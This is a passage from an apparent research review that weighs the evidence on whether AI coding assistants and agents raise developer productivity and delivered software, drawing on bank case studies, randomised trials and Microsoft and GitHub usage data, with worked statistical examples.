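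The small share of time developers spend writing code explains much of the difference between that result and ANZ's. One BNY manager said that improving existing code is 70% to 80% reading and only 10% to 20% writing. In a 40-hour week, that would be four to eight hours of writing, and a 42% cut in that time would save 1.7 to 3.4 hours. Most BNY developers reported saving less than this, so the share of time spent writing doesn't explain the whole difference. Copilot is probably less helpful with a bank's old code than with a new Python puzzle, and some developers may have misjudged their savings.

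Chen and colleagues then interviewed 11 people (three early in their careers, five mid-career and three managers). They used the interviews to identify six factors that a firm should consider when it judges an assistant.

| Factor | What interviewees described |
|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | A developer upgrading 30 to 40 libraries no longer looked for answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site |
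| Frustration and mental effort | A developer had to ask the same question four or five times to get a correct answer |
| Speed and quality of completed tasks | Writing tests could take an hour instead of a day |
| Ease of peer review | Copilot summarised changes for reviewers, but juniors sometimes optimised the wrong thing and left colleagues to fix it |
| Technical expertise | New developers might accept code that works without learning the technology behind it |
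| Ownership of the work | A developer who wrote most of a program knew where to look when it failed |

Eleven interviews can't show how common these experiences are, but they reveal what the other studies could have missed. ANZ's puzzles took minutes, and nobody had to review the answers for release or maintain them a year later. Expertise and ownership matter over months and years. For example, a developer might add a fee rule in one day instead of three, which would count as a success in a study of coding speed, but then need all night to find a fault in it because they never understood the code.

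The interviewees also disagreed about what to count. One suggested comparing how quickly Copilot and a person produce the same number of lines. Another thought the importance of the work and its benefit to the company mattered more than the amount of code. Ant's 55% is hard to interpret by the second standard, because nobody measured what the extra lines were for.

### Two accounts of agents

Two papers from 2026 describe agents working on financial software, and neither has a control group.

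*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) follows one engineer at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, who built a digital signature service between August and September 2025. The bank had planned the project for four people over six three-week work periods, or sprints. The engineer delivered all five features in three sprints. An agent on the bank's own platform drafted the requirements. Devin wrote detailed specifications and then handled routine code, such as connections to other systems, without supervision. For the business rules, the engineer worked with Copilot and reviewed each piece of code.

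The paper's main productivity figure is inconsistent with its other numbers. Vilas Boas and colleagues report that the effort per unit of complexity fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2, "a 51% reduction", but a fall of that size is 75%. Another table gives the new figure as 0.46 hours, which would be a 95% reduction. The same table lists 2.20 as the number of units completed per hour, so the researchers may have reported a rate instead of hours. The scoring system also gives more points to user-interface work, which made up a growing share of the project, and none to some of the set-up work.

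The claim that the project took half the time is based on a comparison with the six-sprint plan. The team had previously delivered four or five features in four sprints. At that pace, five features would take four or five sprints, and the time saved would be between 25% and 40%. The reduction in labour is large against either the plan or the team's past pace. One person worked for nine weeks, while a team of four would have needed 48 to 60 person-weeks at its usual pace.

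But the engineer also co-wrote the paper, and had eight years' experience, four of them with the bank's systems. A senior specialist would probably outperform the team's average even without AI. The quality figures are also less informative than they appear. The 90% acceptance rate on first review reflects the judgement of someone who wanted the project to succeed. All 113 integration tests, which check that parts of the system work together, passed because the bank doesn't release a feature until they do.

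Lead time stayed between 15 and 20 days while the engineer's measured output rose more than fivefold, which may be the most useful finding for other banks. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement in lead time to testing windows, accessibility approvals and handovers to other teams. They don't recommend one-person teams as a normal arrangement, because nobody else understands the product if that person leaves. They suggest two engineers who review each other's direction of the agents, with part-time help from a product specialist. A second engineer would also make it easier for a bank to have different people write and approve a change.

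The other account comes from Zafin, which makes software for banks. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 real requests for changes to two of the company's products. Agents did the work through AIOS, Zafin's system for controlling them, which limits their access, logs their actions and can pause for a person's answer. The estimated saving in effort averaged 38% for a complex pricing system and 76% for an application bankers use to negotiate deals. People had to step in an average of 2.9 times per request.

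Developers estimated how much effort the agents had saved, and a team leader checked the estimates, but nobody timed the same work without agents. All six authors work for Zafin, which has an obvious interest in the result. All 49 requests showed a saving, which is hard to reconcile with experience elsewhere. In Microsoft's .NET project, for example, maintainers closed more than a quarter of the agent's pull requests without merging them. Zafin's sample may have left out requests on which the agents failed. The difference between the two products' savings is more believable than either percentage, because the company used the same method for both and the harder code produced the smaller gain.

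Daya and colleagues call their results descriptive, and say it isn't feasible to make each change twice in a live system, once with agents and once without. A randomised trial wouldn't require that. A bank could take its next 200 suitable tickets, toss a coin for each to decide whether developers may give it to an agent, and record the hours that everyone, including reviewers, spends on it before release. The bank would have to include tickets where the agent failed, because developers also spend time on attempts they abandon. ANZ left its 22 unsolved puzzles out of its count.

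## What do randomised trials in other firms show?

Randomised trials outside finance have mostly found that AI coding assistants help developers, and the best estimates from large companies are gains of 20% to 30%. Those trials tested autocomplete and other tools of 2022 to 2024. The main exception was a trial in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had saved them time. When the researchers repeated the trial with the coding agents of late 2025, developers appeared to work faster with AI. But by then so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that the researchers did not trust their estimate.

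### A web server in 71 minutes

The 56% gain that Gambacorta and colleagues set beside Ant Group's result comes from freelancers doing one small job. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork in May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available. They randomly gave 45 of them Copilot and asked everyone to write a simple web server in JavaScript, a program that takes a browser's request for a page and returns the page or an error. They timed each programmer until the code passed 12 automatic tests, which participants could read beforehand. They paid $160 to anyone who finished within half an hour and $20 to anyone who took more than two and a half hours.

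Thirty-five people in each group finished the task. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from 21% to 89%.

Copilot was unusually well suited to this task. Programmers have published many simple web servers for a model to learn from, and the starting code contained almost nothing that a change could break. Nobody assessed the quality of the finished code, and three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. The trial is good evidence that autocomplete could save a lot of time on small new programs in 2022, but weak evidence about how much time it would save someone changing a fee rule in a twenty-year-old payments system.

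### Everyday work at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measured developers' normal output instead. It combined three experiments in which companies offered Copilot's autocomplete to randomly chosen developers, and counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

| Company | Start | Developers | How chance decided access | Change in pull requests | Standard error |
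|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 | 1,746 | about half got Copilot | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | July 2023 | 320 | 61% got Copilot | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | autumn 2023 | 3,054 | random order of invitations over six weeks | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | | 4,867 in the analysis | | +26.1% | 10.3 |

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate:

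1.96 × 10.3 = 20.2

26.1 − 20.2 = 5.9 and 26.1 + 20.2 = 46.3

The true gain is therefore plausibly anywhere from about 6% to 46%. For a bank with 10,000 developers, that would be equivalent to the output of about 600 to 4,600 extra developers.

The combined figure also depends heavily on Microsoft. Cui and colleagues weighted each experiment by its precision (one divided by the square of its standard error), which gave Microsoft 64% of the weight, Accenture 30%, and the manufacturer only 6%, even though it had the most developers. Neither Accenture's data nor the manufacturer's, taken alone, could rule out a fall in output.

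The results are imprecise, even with thousands of developers, partly because the number of pull requests a developer completes varies widely from week to week. Microsoft's developers completed none in 63% of the weeks in the data, and Accenture's completed none in 87%. One Microsoft developer's count for a single week was 892, and the researchers capped such values to keep them from having too much effect on the average.

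The other reason is that many people ignored the offer. In the first two weeks, only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but the company gave the control group access to it soon afterwards.

To estimate the effect on developers who used Copilot, the researchers treated the random offer as an "instrumental variable". In simplified form, if developers with the offer complete 10% more pull requests than the control group, and their rate of use is 40 percentage points higher, the gain per user is 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25%. The division also magnifies chance errors, so an error of 4 percentage points in the 10% figure becomes 10 points in the 25% figure. The method also assumes that the offer affected output only by encouraging developers to use Copilot. That is plausible at Microsoft, where the offer was an email,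 but less so at Accenture, where the company asked managers to promote the tool and they may also have pressed their teams for more output.

Accenture had started another experiment but abandoned it after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The remaining data gave an estimated 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this experiment lowers the combined gain to 21.3%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 41%.

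Cui and colleagues also analysed their data without using the randomisation, applying difference-in-differences to compare developers who took up Copilot with those who had not. This method gave a gain of 53% at Accenture, where the experiment gave 18%, and 8% at Microsoft, where the experiment gave 27%. The experimental figures are imprecise, so chance may explain part of the gaps. Still, Ant Group's 55% rests on a non-random comparison, and these results don't show whether such a comparison would overstate or understate the gain.

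### Three weeks of diaries at Microsoft

A smaller trial at Microsoft tested whether using Copilot changed engineers' opinions of it. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned engineers who were new to Copilot to get it for three weeks or go without. They analysed data from 35 people who got Copilot, 29 who didn't, and 42 existing users who carried on as before. Participants wrote short daily diaries, and the researchers compared their telemetry with that from the previous six weeks.

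Among engineers who got Copilot, average agreement with the statement "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their trust in the tools didn't change significantly, and neither did the amount of code they changed, the number of pull requests they made or the time they spent developing.

The trial by Butler and colleagues was far too small for its flat output figures to show that Copilot was useless. Microsoft's part of the Cui study followed 1,746 developers for eight months, and its interval still ran from 2% to 53%. The Butler trial had 64 people in its two randomised groups and lasted three weeks. Many of them had little chance to code because of planning, holidays and on-call duty, and people with access to AI reported using it in only 56% of their diary entries.

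Against instructions, a quarter of the control group tried AI tools and a quarter of the treatment group never did. The researchers left these people out of the final sample, which weakens the randomisation. An engineer too busy to try anything new would be excluded from the treatment group but kept in the control group, so the groups might differ in workload even before Copilot had any effect.

### A realistic task at Google

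The task in Google's trial was more realistic than writing a toy server but simpler than everyday work. In summer 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues randomly split 96 Google engineers into two equal groups and asked each engineer to add a logging service to an existing set of changes (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The engineers started with ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code. They had to search Google's internal systems, edit the code, update the tests and get them all to pass.

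One group could use three of Google's own AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and a box for requesting code in plain language. The editor recorded the time, which is more reliable than asking engineers to time themselves, as ANZ did. The researchers acknowledge that evaluating their own team's tools could introduce bias.

The engineers took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, a saving of 16%. The paper's headline figure is 21% because Paradis and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the times and adjusted for differences between the groups. Using logarithms reduces the influence of a few very slow attempts and gives a saving of about 26%. By chance, 44% of the AI group normally coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and heavy coders tended to finish sooner. Adjusting for this and for seniority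 lowered the estimate to 21%.

The confidence interval around the 21% estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more. The result was statistically significant before the adjustment (p = 0.038) but not after it (p = 0.086). Whether the p-value falls above or below 0.05 matters little. The tools probably saved time, but the trial was too small to show precisely how much.

### Sixteen developers who slowed down

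METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial that found a slowdown. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

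Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split any that would take longer than two hours into smaller ones. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

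As at ANZ, every developer worked both with and without AI, so 16 people could provide 246 comparable tasks. The tasks were also listed in advance, so developers would not appear more productive if AI led them to split their work into smaller pieces.

The 136 tasks with AI allowed took an estimated 19% longer than the 110 without it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The estimate adjusts for task difficulty because the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Without that adjustment, the average times differed by 34%.

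AI increased the time the developers took by 19%, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without it took 119. Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some support for five: developers' overoptimism about AI, their close knowledge of the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliable output, and its lack of knowledge that nobody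 had written down. The researchers call this analysis speculative because dividing 246 tasks into subgroups leaves little data in each.

Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they slowed down by about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The choice of participants is a stronger objection. There were only sixteen, METR found some of them through its own contacts, and developers who already depended on AI may have been less willing to join.

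### Felt speed and measured speed

Developers sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. In the web server trial, those with Copilot guessed that it had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain. The control group, who hadn't used Copilot but had watched a one-minute video about it, also guessed 35% on average. Doing the whole task with Copilot apparently taught people little about how much time it saved.

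Developers find it hard to judge how AI affects their speed because they hardly ever do the same task both with and without it. METR's developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6), but they misjudged the effect of AI, which they had no way of observing.

Work may also seem shorter in memory when it takes less effort, and some of METR's developers said that working with AI was less tiring. The time spent checking AI output is also easy to overlook. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which is mainly about how developers supervise agents, cites one study in which most participants preferred Copilot although it didn't make them faster, and another in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions.

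Newer self-reported gains are much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

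BNY's developers could therefore be overestimating or underestimating the time Copilot saves them, so a bank has to time the work to find out the actual saving.

### Why is it hard to keep a group without AI?

METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 participants, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a possible slowdown, but METR thinks both results probably understate the benefit.

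Recruitment was a problem because the developers who expected the most from AI stayed away. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One left out tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose that developer has one such task and eight others that each take two hours without AI, and that AI saves 10% of the time on those eight. Using AI for everything would cut the total from 36 hours to 16.4, a saving of 54%. If the long task were left out of the trial, the measured saving would be 10%.

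Some participants also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Measuring the time spent on tasks became difficult too. If an agent works for 40 minutes while the developer does something unrelated, the developer might report spending five minutes on the task or 45.

METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any speedup. It believes developers gained more in early 2026 than a year before, largely because of conversations with them, but the first group badly misjudged their own speed. The argument about missing tasks doesn't depend on such judgements. If developers hold back the tasks they most want to give to an agent, and are even roughly right about where an agent saves the most time, the trial will miss some of the largest savings.

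The alternatives all have drawbacks. Randomly assigning some people to do all their work without AI would stop them from picking tasks, but even fewer would volunteer. Setting everyone the same task solves that problem but is less realistic. For example, *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) gave 76 developers 25 minutes for a Python or Java exercise. The groups with AI completed more of each exercise, and all ten people who solved everything correctly had AI. Most people will accept 25 minutes without an assistant, but hardly any tasks at a bank are that short.

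Researchers can also compare two AI models without including a no-AI group, as METR did with an older and a newer model. This shows how much the newer model adds, but not how much either improves on working without AI. Researchers can also study records of agents at work. METR (2026) examined transcripts of seven of its staff using Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated that the tool made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because doing some tasks in a tenth of the time doesn't mean people create ten times as much value.

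METR's second trial appears to be the closest thing yet to a randomised trial of coding agents on real work. A bank that randomised AI use for each ticket in a shared queue would avoid one of METR's problems, because developers couldn't hold tickets back.

### Why do the results differ?

Time savings, such as ANZ's 42%, are not directly comparable with gains in output. Google's 21% time saving is equivalent to 27% more tasks an hour, close to the 26% gain in output that Cui and colleagues found. The table converts all the time results in the same way.

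| Trial | Code | Result with AI | 95% interval | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | new toy program | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less | +126% |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–2023 | everyday company work | 26% more pull requests | 6% to 46% more | not measured |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | unfamiliar company code | 21% less time | 40% less to 3% more | +27% |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | developers' own projects | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more | −16% |
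| METR, late 2025, returning developers | developers' own projects | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more | +22% |
| METR, late 2025, new recruits | developers' own projects | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more | +4% |

Task length explains little of the difference in the trials' results, because the web server, Google's logging service and the average METR task all took between one and three hours. The tasks differed in how much existing code they involved. Developers built the server from a skeleton, whereas a change to one of METR's projects had to fit in with about a million lines of code.

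Familiarity with the code probably matters more. Google's engineers started with code they had never seen, so an assistant could save them some searching. METR's developers already knew where everything was, and AI slowed them down most on the tasks they knew best. A bank developer who has looked after the fee code for ten years is more like METR's developers, whereas a recent hire is closer to Google's engineers.

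The trials also stopped timing tasks at different points. At Google and in the web server trial, the task ended when the tests passed. METR's developers included the time they spent making the changes that reviewers asked for. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or important tests. Such an agent would seem much slower if the measured time included finishing that work than if it ended when the tests passed.

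METR's first trial had a worse result than Google's even though its developers had newer tools, so better tools can't explain that difference. Better tools are a more likely reason for the change between METR's two trials, at least for the ten people who took part in both, although the missing tasks make that comparison uncertain too.

Finally, a tool can raise output without saving time. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. If METR had measured productivity in lines of code, as the Ant Group study did, it would have reported a large gain, even though the tools slowed developers down. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* found 187 different measures in the research on AI assistants and productivity, while a typical study used five. None of the trials here tested how easily colleagues could maintain the code later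 or how much the developers learned, though other trials have.

The choice of measure matters even when everyone measures accurately. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours on four pull requests. AI then doubles the speed of the pull requests but doesn't help with documents. If the engineer keeps dividing the day in half, the number of pull requests rises from four to eight, a gain of 100%. But the old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a 33% gain in speed, and the new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a 50% gain. METR shows that the gain in value should lie between 33% and 50% if the engineer divides the time sensibly. If the engineer had instead spent the two saved hours on documents, the number of pull requests would have stayed at four and shown no gain.

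## Do coding agents increase the software that teams deliver?

Coding agents probably increase the amount of finished software, but by much less than they increase code. Microsoft engineers who used command-line agents in January 2026 went on to merge about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. On GitHub, three generations of AI coding tools together raised developers' commits by about 180% and their releases by about 30%. None of these figures comes from a randomised trial, so each may partly reflect who takes up the tools and when. A bank whose approval process is already at capacity could see a smaller rise in releases.

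### How much more did Microsoft's engineers merge?

Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI between January 5 and 11, 2026. They kept only those who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout, and counted a pull request only if it was merged within 28 days of being opened. For comparison, they randomly split engineers who never used either agent into ten groups and averaged each group's daily output. They fitted a statistical model to how the early users' output had moved with those ten averages over the previous 461 days, then used it to predict the early users' output for the next 115 days. Holidays and company-wide deadlines affect everyone, so the model can allow for them.

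The early users merged 24.0% more than the model predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). A check using a false start date in October found a difference near zero (interval −10.6% to 8.6%), so the early users probably weren't already pulling far ahead in the autumn. However, a large project that began in January could still explain the increase.

The engineers in the comparison group could use Copilot's autocomplete, chat and agent mode in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding a command-line agent to those tools. A bank with no AI tools might gain more from its first one.

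Users and non-users also work together, which could make the gain look larger than it is. If non-users review many of the extra pull requests, they have less time for their own. Suppose each group merges 100 pull requests a week before the rollout. Afterwards, users merge 118 and non-users, busy reviewing, merge 95. The gap is 24%, but the company's total has risen by only 6.5%, from 200 to 213. If non-users had stayed at 100 and users had reached 124, the gap would be the same, but the total would have risen by 12%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues didn't measure how much reviewing the extra pull requests required.

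As with ANZ's first Copilot users, the engineers who started in the first week were probably among the keenest, so the average gain across all developers would probably be smaller.

### Does the gain last?

The gain showed no clear sign of fading over nearly four months, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, by contrast, the early gain from the Cursor editor had disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the agents of 2026 are better tools, and because the Cursor study averaged whole projects, whose gains can shrink as less enthusiastic people start using the tool.

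Model upgrades may also hide some decline in the gains from coding agents. Demirer and colleagues tracked developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release in 2025. The rise in their commits shrank and then levelled off under Anthropic's Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models, but grew sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose model stayed the same, showed no such recovery. If agents' gains depend on regular upgrades, a bank that takes a year to approve each new model may not keep them.

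The first week of a pilot is a particularly poor measure of an agent's lasting effect. In the same GitHub data, commits rose by 259% in the week that developers first used an agent, probably because they were trying it out. Five to seven months later, the gain was 109%.

### Busy people and busy weeks

Developers who choose to use an assistant may have been more active all along. In *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025) examined two years of commits by 25 Copilot users and 14 non-users at NAV, Norway's labour and welfare agency, which gave Copilot to about 100 volunteers in September 2023. Before the users got Copilot, they were already adding 188 lines of code a week, compared with the non-users' 80. In the year after, the users added about 200 lines a week and the non-users about 70, so most of the difference between the groups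 existed before Copilot.

Difference-in-differences gives a much smaller figure:

(200 − 188) − (70 − 80) = 12 + 10 = 22 lines a week

That is about 12% of the users' earlier output. The researchers found no statistically significant change in users' activity after they got Copilot. With only 39 people, the study can't rule out a moderate gain, and it covers only NAV's public code and the 2023 and 2024 versions of Copilot. It is more useful as a warning about comparing users with non-users. None of the Copilot users thought they had become less productive, although many were committing less than before.

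Murphy-Hill and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each engineer's weeks with that same engineer's other weeks. They found a 15% gain in weeks with three days of agent use, compared with the 50% gain in weeks with five or more.

The gain from using agents five days a week is suspiciously large compared with the gain from three. If each day added the same amount, a 15% gain from three days would imply 25% from five. Engineers who use agents all week may get better results by running several tasks at once. But engineers also tend to use agents more and merge more pull requests when they work a full week.

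### Comparing weeks with equal coding time

In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) tried to separate the effect of Copilot from the effect of a busy week. They studied 16,223 engineers in Microsoft's cloud and AI organisation from February to December 2025, looking at Copilot in code editors, not the command-line agent. They left out weeks in which an engineer spent less than ten hours at the computer and sorted the rest by how many suggestions, prompts and acceptances Copilot recorded.

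| Copilot interactions in the week | Share of all weeks | Extra pull requests compared with no use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% | comparison weeks |
| 1 to 41 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 42 to 164 | 22.5% | 39.4% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | 40.5% |

The percentages compare weeks in which the same engineer spent the same time in code editors and web browsers. If an engineer would open two pull requests in a week with 20 hours of coding and no Copilot, the estimate implies they would open 2.8 in a week with the same hours of coding and heavy Copilot use. The researchers estimated the effect of coding time from the data instead of dividing pull requests by hours, because doubling an engineer's coding time doesn't double their pull requests.

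Because the estimate holds coding time equal, it also leaves out any hours that Copilot saves. If an engineer finishes early and uses the time to start another change, that extra change doesn't count towards the 40.5%. Heilman and colleagues therefore think the full effect could be larger.

They ran several checks for other explanations:

- Use of Microsoft's AI tools in Word, Excel, Teams and similar programs had almost no relation to pull requests (about 3% at most), so a general enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the result.
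- An engineer's Copilot use predicted only 1% to 2% more pull requests by teammates, which makes a shared team deadline an unlikely cause.
- Use in the previous week added almost nothing to the prediction, so long productive spells don't seem to be the reason.
- Pull requests that touched seven or more files rose by 70% in the heaviest weeks, so engineers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

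These checks are useful, but they don't address a problem in how the study measures Copilot use. Autocomplete offers suggestions as an engineer types, so the number of interactions partly reflects how much code the engineer wrote. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours in the editor one week tracing a fault and 20 hours the next week writing the fix. Copilot makes few suggestions in the first week, when the engineer opens no pull request, and many in the second, when the engineer opens one. Pull requests would rise with Copilot use while coding time stayed the same, even if every suggestion were useless. This could also explain the bigger effect on large pull requests, since they usually take more typing.

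Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that easier tasks or a burst of motivation could raise both Copilot use and output. Consistent with that, engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' pull requests in weeks of heavy Copilot use. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that engineers didn't simply swap reviewing for writing code, but it might also mean that those weeks were productive in general. The study's 413,732 weeks of data make the estimate very precise but don't remove this kind of bias.

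### Copilot CLI or Claude Code?

The Microsoft study of command-line agents also compared engineers who used only Copilot CLI with those who used only Claude Code. Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tool than in weeks when they didn't. For Claude Code users, the increase was 11.4%. The intervals for the two estimates are narrow and far apart, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

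The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot CLI. They disclose this and call the result surprising, since public comparisons in early 2026 generally favoured Claude Code for this kind of work. They suggest that engineers may have used the two agents for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI was better adapted to how Microsoft's engineers work.

Copilot CLI might also look better because its users opened it on more days, since the comparison treats a week with one day of use the same as a week with five. Another possible reason is that Microsoft gave Claude Code only to certain divisions and individuals, whose work may have differed from everyone else's.

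The GitHub data give the opposite ranking. Demirer and colleagues estimate that pull requests rose by 146% after developers adopted Claude Code, but by 21% after they adopted Copilot's agent inside the editor (a different product from Copilot CLI). They warn that Claude Code may have attracted more sophisticated programmers, who would benefit more from any tool. Neither comparison is a sound basis for a bank to choose a supplier. A bank would learn more by assigning the agents to its own teams at random.

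### From commits to releases

Customers don't benefit from a pull request until the bank releases the code. Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra GitHub activity led to releases, five to seven months after developers adopted each generation of tool.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents beside the developer | Unattended agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% | 1,627.8% |
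| Files changed | 50.8% | 187.0% | 52.4% | 290.2% |
| Commits | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% | 178.6% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 148.3% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 52.9% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% | no estimate | 30.5% |

The totals are simple sums, on the reasoning that developers keep using older tools when they adopt newer ones. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the study didn't observe a 180% rise in commits in any single group. The total for releases has only two parts because the unattended agents in the study can't publish releases.

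The release figure is the most relevant to a bank but also the weakest. Calculating a percentage change requires earlier output to compare with, so the researchers had to drop everyone who had published no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption. For agents, that left about 14,000 cases of a developer adopting a tool, compared with about 121,000 for commits. The release figure could therefore be lower than the commit figure partly because the two describe different people.

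Busy spells may also account for much of the rise in releases. Releases rose by 12.4% after developers adopted Docker, a packaging tool that doesn't use AI. The researchers say such tools have much smaller effects than AI at every stage. That is true for commits (23% compared with 109%), but the gap is much narrower for releases (12% compared with 20%). If the whole Docker effect came from busy spells and the estimate for agents had the same bias, agents would have raised releases by only about 8%. That figure is probably too low, since Docker makes software easier to release and may itself have increased releases.

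The results also differ between agents. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but by about 1% with Copilot's in-editor agent and not at all with OpenAI's Codex. Releases were roughly unchanged among the 10% of developers who had released most often before adopting an agent. The researchers trimmed extreme values, which may hide some gains in that group. Still, a bank's established teams could be more like these developers than like the average GitHub user.

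But a count of releases can miss real gains, because a team with a fixed monthly release date may include more changes in each release.

### Do people use the extra software?

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Before coding agents spread, 30,000 to 50,000 new apps appeared in Apple's store each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. The number of new Chrome browser extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026, although that growth began before coding agents were common.

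The extra apps didn't lead to more use. Each month's new apps on Apple's store received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months as before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people have no more time for apps than before.

The paper concludes that the additional apps mostly aren't reaching users, but more apps may have found a small audience even as the typical new app did worse. If the share of apps that passed ten ratings fell from 21% of 50,000 to 14% of 100,000, the number that did so still rose from 10,500 to 14,000.

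Most of a bank's software doesn't have to compete for attention as apps in an app store do. A new fee rule, for example, applies to every customer as soon as the bank releases it. But the app stores show that releasing more software doesn't necessarily add value, and the same is true of internal tools if nobody opens them.

### Why do the gains shrink along the way?

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. For example, somebody has to turn a set of commits into a pull request that colleagues can accept. If AI produces more commits but people put in the same effort, only part of the gain passes on to the next stage.

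How much extra code increases the software a team delivers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is zero, code and reviewing are needed in fixed proportions, so extra code without extra reviewing adds nothing to what the team delivers. The higher the elasticity, the more extra code can make up for scarce reviewing. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, so more code is a poor substitute for human effort.

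The formula for one stage is:

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

A is the factor by which output arriving from the previous stage changes, and G is the factor by which this stage's output changes. θ (theta) is the weight on the arriving output, 1 − θ is the weight on human effort, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.25, ρ is −0.75 ÷ 0.25 = −3.

As an illustration, suppose that code and human effort have equal weights, so θ is 0.5, and that AI raises the amount of code to 2.8 times its old level:

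2.8^(−3) = 0.0456

0.5 × 0.0456 + 0.5 = 0.5228

0.5228^(−1/3) = 1.24

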